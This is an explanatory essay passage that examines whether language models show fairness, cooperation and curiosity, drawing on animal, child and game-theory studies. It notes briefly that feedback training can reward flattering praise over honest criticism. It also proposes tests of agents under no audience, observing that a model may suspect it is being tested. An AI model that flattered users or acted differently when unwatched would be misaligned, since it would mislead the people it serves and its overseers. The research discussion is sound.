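The evidence for a sense of fairness in animals is much weaker. It began with a famous 2003 experiment in which Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* recounts that the monkeys often refused to trade, or rejected their cucumber, when a neighbour got a grape for the same task. Later researchers reported similar results in capuchins, chimpanzees, macaques and dogs, but several attempts to repeat the finding failed.

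A monkey could reject cucumber for reasons that have nothing to do with its neighbour's luck:

- The sight of a grape may make cucumber less appealing, even if nobody gets the grape.
- The monkey may be disappointed in the person, who could have given it a grape and didn't.
- It may have earned grapes earlier in the experiment and dislike the change.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original records of 23 studies, covering 302 animals from 18 species and 60,430 observations. The odds of a refusal were about 67 per cent higher when better food was visible. But in trials where better food was visible, whether a partner got it made almost no difference. This estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be anything from a 32 per cent fall in the odds to a 41 per cent rise. The analysis left out experiments with dogs,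 which have often reported inequity aversion.

Bonobos may be an exception. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025), Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues found that bonobos traded less often when a partner got better food. In a second experiment, where either a person or a machine gave out the food, the bonobos refused most often when a machine gave a partner the better reward. Disappointment with a person can't explain those refusals. But the bonobos didn't refuse more when a person favoured the partner, although they had in the first experiment, and the researchers can't explain why. With only six new animals, the results are hard to interpret.

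Even a reliable effect might not be inequity aversion. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that refusing food in these experiments makes the outcome more unequal, because the partner keeps its reward. If cucumber is worth 1 point and a grape is worth 3, a monkey that eats its cucumber is 2 points behind its partner, while one that throws it away is 3 behind. An agent with the fairness formula from the apple games would eat the cucumber. The monkey's refusal looks more like a protest, which makes sense only if someone might respond to it.

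### Fairness in seven societies

Unlike the monkeys, children in one experiment could cancel both rewards. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An adult set out treats for two children, and one of them decided whether to accept. If she refused, neither child got anything. Some unequal offers gave her one treat and the other child four, and others did the reverse.

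Refusing the larger share takes a much stronger dislike of inequality than refusing the smaller one. In the same formula, with envy weight a and guilt weight b, accepting the smaller share scores 1 − 3a, so a child should refuse it if a is greater than 1/3. Accepting the larger share scores 4 − 3b, so she should refuse it only if b is greater than 4/3.

Children in all seven societies began refusing the smaller share, as early as four to six in Canada and the United States and as late as about ten in Mexico. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda began refusing the larger share, and they did so several years later. Blake and colleagues suggest that culture has more influence on this second kind of fairness. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why children there also refused the larger share. Children in the other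 four societies may still begin to refuse it as adults.

The more widespread reaction isn't necessarily about fairness. A child who refuses one treat so that another child can't have four may be protecting her status, acting out of spite, or just feeling frustrated. According to *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness*, people sometimes reject a smaller share even when nobody else's reward is at stake. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* notes that adults also turn down many unequal offers from a computer, though fewer than from a person. This partly supports Byrnes's suspicion that what looks like envy can be disappointment.

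Neither frustration nor the usual evolutionary theories can explain why a child would give up the larger share. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) asked Finnish children to divide five erasers among themselves, a sibling, another child they knew and a stranger. The children could make the shares equal only by throwing one eraser away. Kin selection suggests giving the extra one to the sibling, and reciprocal altruism suggests giving it to someone who could return the favour. The researchers found no sign that either influenced the children's dislike of having more than others. A social norm, or concern for what others would think, may be a better explanation.

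### The argument from sociopathy

Byrnes's main biological evidence that intelligence doesn't need social drives comes from people who lack some of them. He has known people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, who understood language, mathematics and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. An AI that could do everything they can would count as generally intelligent. He also mentions a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and few negative social emotions but is generally intelligent.

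Clinical research supports the distinction between recognising a feeling and being moved by it. Newen and colleagues note that people with psychopathy or narcissistic personality disorder can be very good at taking another person's perspective.

A single highly intelligent person with almost no empathy would show that strong empathy isn't necessary for intelligence. The argument is convincing in that limited form, which doesn't depend on people with weak empathy being cleverer than average.

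People with weak empathy may have strong social drives of other kinds, so their case doesn't show that intelligence needs no social drives at all. Someone with narcissistic personality disorder usually craves admiration. Byrnes observes that the sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. Losing Sympathy Reward may have little effect on a child's ability to learn if she still wants attention and approval.

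These people also grew up with others who fed them, talked to them and sent them to school, and many of those others presumably had ordinary social drives. Even a child who can learn algebra without caring about her teacher might have no teacher if nobody cared about children. So the evidence shows that one person can become intelligent without much empathy in a society where most people have it, but not that a whole population without empathy would have developed language or mathematics.

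That limitation matters less for an AI, because its developers have their own reasons to teach it. It would matter more for agents that had to learn everything from one another, since none would have a reason to teach unless teaching brought a reward.

### What makes a drive social

A drive can be social because it evolved to deal with others, because it needs experience of others to develop, or because it needs a model of their minds to work. These are separate claims, and the evidence for each varies by drive.

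| Drive | Did it evolve for social reasons? | Does it need social experience to develop? | Does it need a model of other minds to operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Probably not in general, though interest in others may have | No sign that the basic form does | No, but such a model helps a child to learn from adults |
| Empathy | Probably | In rats, experience determines whom they help | Not for a simple reaction to distress, but yes for understanding unfamiliar needs |
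| Dislike of getting less | Unclear, since part of it may be frustration | It appeared in all seven societies, at different ages | Not if the shares are visible |
| Dislike of getting more | Unclear | Culture seems to matter a great deal | Not for comparing visible shares, but perhaps for caring what others think |

The answers for curiosity are less certain than they seem, because every baby in these experiments had already spent months with people who responded to them, and it would be unethical to raise a child without company to see whether they became curious. But the curiosity drive can respond to a moving box without any information about other people, which matters most for Byrnes's comparison.

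Only the last column bears directly on how hard a drive is to program. Evolutionary origin says little about that. Parents probably evolved to respond to crying for social reasons, but a programmer could write

reward = −1 × loudness of crying

and use an ordinary sound classifier to measure it. Like a detector for tears, the rule would be crude, because it takes no account of how the baby feels. That would be just as true if crying had evolved for some other reason.

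An ancient, non-social origin doesn't make an ability easy to build either. Animals walked over rough ground long before anyone played chess, but engineers built a machine that could beat the world chess champion well before they built one that could walk reliably through a forest.

Evolution also had limits that don't apply to engineers. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that made birds feed their cousins would disappear if the feeding reduced the birds' own reproduction too much. An AI doesn't have to leave descendants, so its designers could in principle have it give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a sister's.

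## Whether training on human text reverses the order

Chatbots comfort the bereaved and recommend fair shares, although language models didn't evolve among relatives and rivals and nobody has given them the sympathy circuit that Byrnes describes. They learned to do this from human writing, which is full of sympathy, fairness and arguments about both. Curiosity seems harder to learn from text, and several research groups are trying to add it with special rewards. In language models, social behaviour may therefore come before curiosity, the opposite of what one would expect from Byrnes's argument.

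### How predicting text could teach consideration

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Suppose a letter begins, "I was so sorry to hear about your father." The model will predict the rest better if it represents the reader as bereaved and the writer as wanting to comfort her. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains this in terms of a persona, the set of traits, values and habits of style that stay the same across everything one person writes. Someone may be formal at work and casual with friends, but a model that has inferred both the persona and the situation can predict what she will write in either setting.

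Pretraining alone produces a model that will continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a theory by Marks and colleagues (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The paper also reports that further training on stories about human characters could give the Assistant those characters' traits, although the stories contained no direct evidence of what the Assistant was like.

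Studies of the networks themselves also suggest that much of this social material is present before the later training begins. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotional content from a model's internal activity as accurately before that training as after it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of activity corresponding to character traits appeared early in pretraining, and that adding these early patterns to the finished model still changed its character.

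These results support the mechanism, but they only show what a model can represent. A novelist can represent a murderer's rage without being angry, and a model may likewise encode and recognise sadness accurately without being moved by it. High empathy ratings in conversation would have the same limitation, since they measure how a reply seems to the reader.

### Offers and refusals

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People give away about 28 per cent on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the game, using ten neutral wordings and repeating each ten times. Most of the models usually split the money equally. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, and only Qwen noticeably tended to keep more.

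The inequity-aversion formula never recommends giving away more than half, because the giver would then have less money and also dislike being behind.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all but one of the models it tested would also accept less than people do in the ultimatum game, where the second player can refuse the first player's offer and leave both with nothing. GPT was willing to accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs. If the pot were $10, accepting $1 would score 1 − 8a under the fairness formula, so a player with an envy weight a above 1/8 would refuse.

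Children in the seven-society experiment did the opposite, refusing the smaller share more readily than the larger one. The models were generous and seemed to show little aversion to receiving less, as one would expect of a polite assistant. Einwiller and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including that the models have no interests of their own or that they treat an equal split as the safe answer.

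The results also shift with wording and stakes:

- DeepSeek's own system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation, made several companies' models more generous.
- Gemini tended to give away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people become less generous as the sum grows.
- Gemini was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", although they are the same currency.

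One word can change how much a model gives away. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Llama model gave away 46.4 per cent when assigned no character, 49.1 per cent when called generous and 22.1 per cent when called selfish. This shows that the model's usual generosity is easy to override. It doesn't prove that the generosity is shallow, because a person asked to play a selfish character might change just as much.

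*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do. But economists have studied the game so often that the models may have learned this effect from published descriptions.

### Cooperation depends on the developer

If human text were enough to make a model cooperative, models trained on similar text should cooperate about equally. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. The options were labeled with random letters, and the models knew there would be ten rounds.

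The models coordinated with a partner about equally well, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play only once. The rates also changed greatly between generations, falling from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Size may explain part of this, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

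Affonso attributes most of the variation to differences in how the companies train their models after pretraining. If he is right, training on human text makes a cooperative character possible, but developers decide whether users get it. That fits Byrnes's argument from incentives better than the idea that models become kind just by learning from human data.

The last round is a useful test of motive. A partner can no longer retaliate, so an agent that cooperates only for gain should stop cooperating.

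| Player | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |
| People in similar games | – | 10–20% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the purely selfish agent in the sharing game. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that Claude doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game.

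An even simpler explanation is that Claude Opus 4.6 was copying its partner's last move. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected, which is close to what copying would produce. A player that only copies would cooperate with a friendly partner in round ten without valuing anything. Copying would also explain much of the fall from nearly 100 per cent, because some of Claude's partners were simple programs that defected. Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for the largest models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

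### How language models explore

Researchers, including Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), often test exploration by offering a choice of levers with unknown payouts. Early studies of this kind found that models often explored inefficiently. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave models the same tasks that people had done, and distinguished random exploration from directed exploration, which means trying a lever because you know little about it.

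Models that reasoned before answering used about as much of each kind of exploration as people did when there were two levers whose average payouts stayed the same. When there were four levers whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, people were better at directed exploration and lost the fewest points. The models included o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

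When pulling a lever both earns points and provides information, it is hard to know why an agent pulled it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The player has four buttons. Three show red half the time, and one shows red 90 per cent of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the unusual button, and only that answer counts.

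Each button starts with a 25 per cent chance of being the unusual one. If you press button A and see red, its chance rises to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%

and if you see green, it falls to about 6 per cent. In this game the best policy is always to press the most likely button available. A perfect player would name the right button 67.8 per cent of the time. People managed about 61 per cent, and so did the best model, GPT-5 mini.

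Several models were at least as good as people at drawing a conclusion from the evidence they had, but every model chose its presses less well than people did. Longer reasoning reduced the loss in success rate from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0.

That is a weakness in gathering evidence, but not necessarily a lack of curiosity. The player needs information to reach a goal, so a perfect calculator with no curiosity drive would do better than people. Research on lever and button games can show that a model explores badly without showing why.

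Exploration in open-ended games depends more on knowledge. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan and Xie, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but o1, an early reasoning model, did not. The other models mainly chose combinations they were uncertain about, while people also considered which elements would give them more options later. Training on human text can help with this kind of exploration. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models were useful for suggesting what to try when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, although they did worse than a simple linear regression at using the results of earlier choices.

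Asking questions is not always a sign of curiosity. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions in four collections of conversations, including one in which people wrote the assistant's replies. Only 17 to 28 per cent invited explanation, reflection or new possibilities. Many of the rest asked for details of the task or checked whether the user wanted more.

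Even the curious-sounding questions were often for the user's benefit. A tutor who asks, "What assumptions are you making?" may already know the answer. Borah and colleagues use the term "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour. They found that users tended to write longer and more inquisitive replies after such questions, but they didn't assign the questions at random, so those users may already have been more engaged.

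### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers can reward a language model for curiosity during training, but they have to decide what it should be curious about. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave a model a bonus for answers that it found surprising itself. The bonus is

B = −average of log p(each word)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word before writing it. If a two-word answer had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, B would be about 1.04. If both were 0.9, it would be about 0.11.

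An uncapped bonus could teach the model to write strange nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limited it:

reward = score + weight × the smaller of (|score| / κ) and (α × B)

The score depends on whether the answer is correct, and κ and α are settings that the designer chooses. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the weight is 1, κ is 2 and α is 0.5. The two answers in the example would get these rewards:

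| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 1.05 | −0.95 |
| Surprising answer | 1.50 | −0.50 |

A correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, but the reward is highest for correct answers the model was unlikely to give and lowest for confident mistakes. In a small model trained on mathematics problems, the bonus raised the average score on four tests from 48.2 to 50.6. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent.

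The bonus improved the average only when Dai and colleagues reduced the bonus during training. When they left it at full strength, the average was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. That fits Byrnes's suggestion that curiosity may be most useful early on and that developers could later switch it off.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects that this isn't curiosity, because the model is rewarded for surprise at its own words, not at how the world responds. The paper gives the example of an agent studying a new material. The agent could come up with varied hypotheses and test them in any order, which would be exploration by chance. A curious agent would predict what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that would teach it most.

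The distinction is useful because the bonus in *CDE* encourages variety, which can be valuable without curiosity. But Amayuelas and colleagues also require a curious agent to keep what it learns after its context (the text it can currently see) is gone. That seems too strict, because a person with severe amnesia can be curious about a visitor and forget the conversation an hour later.

Some systems come closer to ordinary curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues describe one, WorldLLM, which writes hypotheses about its surroundings, revises them and chooses actions according to how well the hypotheses predict the results. Rewarding prediction error worked best, while rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* explains part of the difficulty. A model can learn from its context without changing its network,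 but in most environments its ordinary prediction errors can't replace the repeat test that measuring learning progress requires.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalises observations that add nothing to an agent's knowledge. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists five such methods and notes that nobody has compared them on the same tests, so it is hard to tell which is best.

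Adding curiosity to a language model is more complicated than the one-line formula, but researchers have several ways to do it. They are working on it because a model can't choose what to learn next during pretraining.

### Whether human data replaces exploration

A language model may not need much curiosity, because people have already explored for it. A reply to Soares's essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* points to the enormous amount of human data, including video of people attempting idiotic stunts. An AI could learn from people's many mistakes and unnecessary experiments without repeating them. Copies of an AI can also pool their experience, like the robots that could explore without being curious.

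In the lever example, human text is like someone telling the agent what reward the new lever gives, so it doesn't have to risk a pull to find out. A model trained on the manuals for a million levers has a large advantage over a learner that starts from nothing.

Byrnes's argument from necessity is therefore weaker here, but that doesn't show that curiosity was unnecessary. Curious people did much of the exploring and wrote down what they found, so the model benefits from their curiosity without having it. It benefits from other people's kindness in the same way.

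An agent also can't learn from human data what is currently wrong with a particular company's software. It has to inspect the software and then act on what it finds. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a study by Engländer and colleagues (2026) in which agents discovered useful information in their surroundings but failed to act on it. Training on more text about other companies' software wouldn't necessarily fix that failure.

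Another commenter on Soares's essay asked how an AI would first become intelligent enough to plan its own investigations. He expects developers to include a curiosity drive because it lets an AI keep improving through practice that takes few resources. That seems most likely for skills that people haven't recorded or that an AI can take further than people have, because reading takes fewer resources than practice for everything else.

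### Whether human feedback is a social reward

After pretraining, developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers. A second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the model receives that prediction as its reward. Some developers also write principles and have a language model judge the answers against them.

A social drive is one whose reward depends on other agents' feelings, outcomes or opinions. A rating is an opinion, so during training on ratings the model has a reward function that is social in a limited sense. This function resembles Approval Reward more than Sympathy Reward, because it depends on whether people like the answer, not on how they fare afterwards. Suppose a woman asks whether her job application is ready. If praise would get a rating of 9 and honest criticism a 6, the training favours praise, even if she would get the job only after hearing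 the criticism.

People get Approval Reward all their lives, often just by imagining what a friend would think, but a model usually stops receiving human ratings when its training ends. Those ratings also depend only on what the judge can see, so Byrnes's objection to penalties for lying applies to them too.

Written principles pose a harder problem for his view. The grounding problem arises because a robot's concept of a sad friend has no label. But a language model learns its concepts together with the words for them, so a developer can write a short rule, such as "be considerate of people who are upset", and have the model apply it to situations nobody listed. The developer doesn't have to know where the network stores the concept "upset".

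Developers can also search for the concept directly. Zhang and colleagues compared their Llama model's activity in response to the words "generous" and "selfish" and found the 2,048 internal features, or 0.024 per cent of the total, that best distinguished the two. They combined some of these features into one adjustment and applied it while the model played a different game, in which an investor decides how much money to entrust to a partner. Average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the investor's money when they pushed the model towards generosity, and fell to 2.8 per cent when they pushed it towards selfishness. The same adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles that did not involve other people.

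This is close to letting a network learn first and then looking inside it, which evolution could not do. Human text has made part of the grounding problem much easier. But Zhang and colleagues found features connected with generous choices, not with a belief that a particular person is suffering, and they adjusted the model from outside instead of giving it a reward. A penalty for believing that a user was sad would also share Sympathy Reward's weakness, since the model could learn to ignore signs of sadness.

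*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* cites Tennant and colleagues (2025), who used moral intrinsic rewards in training to steer models towards chosen norms. A developer can therefore add either curiosity or a moral rule to a language model, and in both cases the hard part is deciding exactly what to reward.

### Imitation and motive

Byrnes agrees that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and says this is unsurprising because they learn by imitating people who have it. He doesn't know whether the behaviour would last as models became more powerful, and he doesn't expect language models to lead to general intelligence. His claim that social drives will be absent by default applies to AI that learns mainly from rewards, as he thinks the brain does.

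Imitation is as good a reason to doubt a model's curiosity as to doubt its fairness. A model that splits ten dollars equally may be producing the kind of answer that people approve of, and it has given up nothing, because it couldn't have spent the money. Similarly, a model that asks "What else might explain this?" may have learned that thoughtful people ask such questions.

It would be just as wrong to treat a model's poor exploration as proof that it has no curiosity, and its generous offers as proof that it cares. The button game requires skill, so a curious model could still play it badly. Offering an equal split takes no skill, and a polite model could do it without caring about the other player.

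Imitating human text probably gives a model more social behaviour than exploratory behaviour. Much of what a kind person does for someone who is grieving is say comforting things, and human writing contains millions of examples. Exploration takes many steps, each depending on what the last one revealed, and people often record only what they found. That would explain why considerate behaviour appears before exploration in language models, even if the models have no drive toward either.

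But learning something by imitation doesn't rule out coming to value it. Children copy their parents' manners before they understand them, and some grow up to care about the people they are polite to. Something similar could happen to a language model, so we can't tell whether it has a motive for a behaviour just from knowing where the behaviour came from.

### Telling a motive from a manner

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for curiosity that researchers could adapt for kindness. They would give an agent several actions that are about equally good for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. If the agent has a curiosity reward, removing it should make the preference disappear. In the kindness version, one of the equally good actions would help a person whom nobody had mentioned.

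A stronger test would make both kinds of behaviour reduce the agent's chance of finishing its task. Suppose an agent trained to finish tasks has 20 actions in which to fix a program. In one version, it finds a strange but unrelated log entry. In another, it finds a mistake that will delete a stranger's files. Researchers could vary how many actions it takes to investigate the entry or warn the stranger, and measure how many the agent would give up at the risk of failing. A harmless distraction of the same length would show how much of this was just the agent being easily distracted.

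They would then change the conditions:

- **No audience.** The agent would have good reason to think that nobody would read its record or learn what it had done. Researchers would need to check that it believed this, since a model may have read about such experiments and suspect one.
- **No usual method.** The tool for sending messages would be broken. An agent that wanted to protect the files might copy them or leave a note, while one that had only learned to send polite warnings might do nothing. For curiosity, researchers would disable the log viewer and see whether the agent found another way to investigate.
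- **Further training.** The agent would receive rewards only for speed in a different kind of task, with no reward or penalty for helping or investigating. Researchers would measure how quickly each behaviour faded, and whether it returned when there was time to spare.

Further training is the hardest of these to interpret, because it can remove a real value as well as a habit. An agent that stopped warning people after a million rewards for speed might once have cared about them. The broken message tool is more informative, because an agent has little reason to find a new way of helping unless it wants the result or expects to gain from it. That is why the researchers would combine it with conditions in which the agent would lose something by helping and no one is watching.

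If agents made sacrifices to warn others under all these conditions, but not to investigate, training on human text would have reversed the order of their motives as well as their behaviour. If they stopped both warning and investigating as soon as either required a sacrifice, they would have learned only to sound kind and curious.
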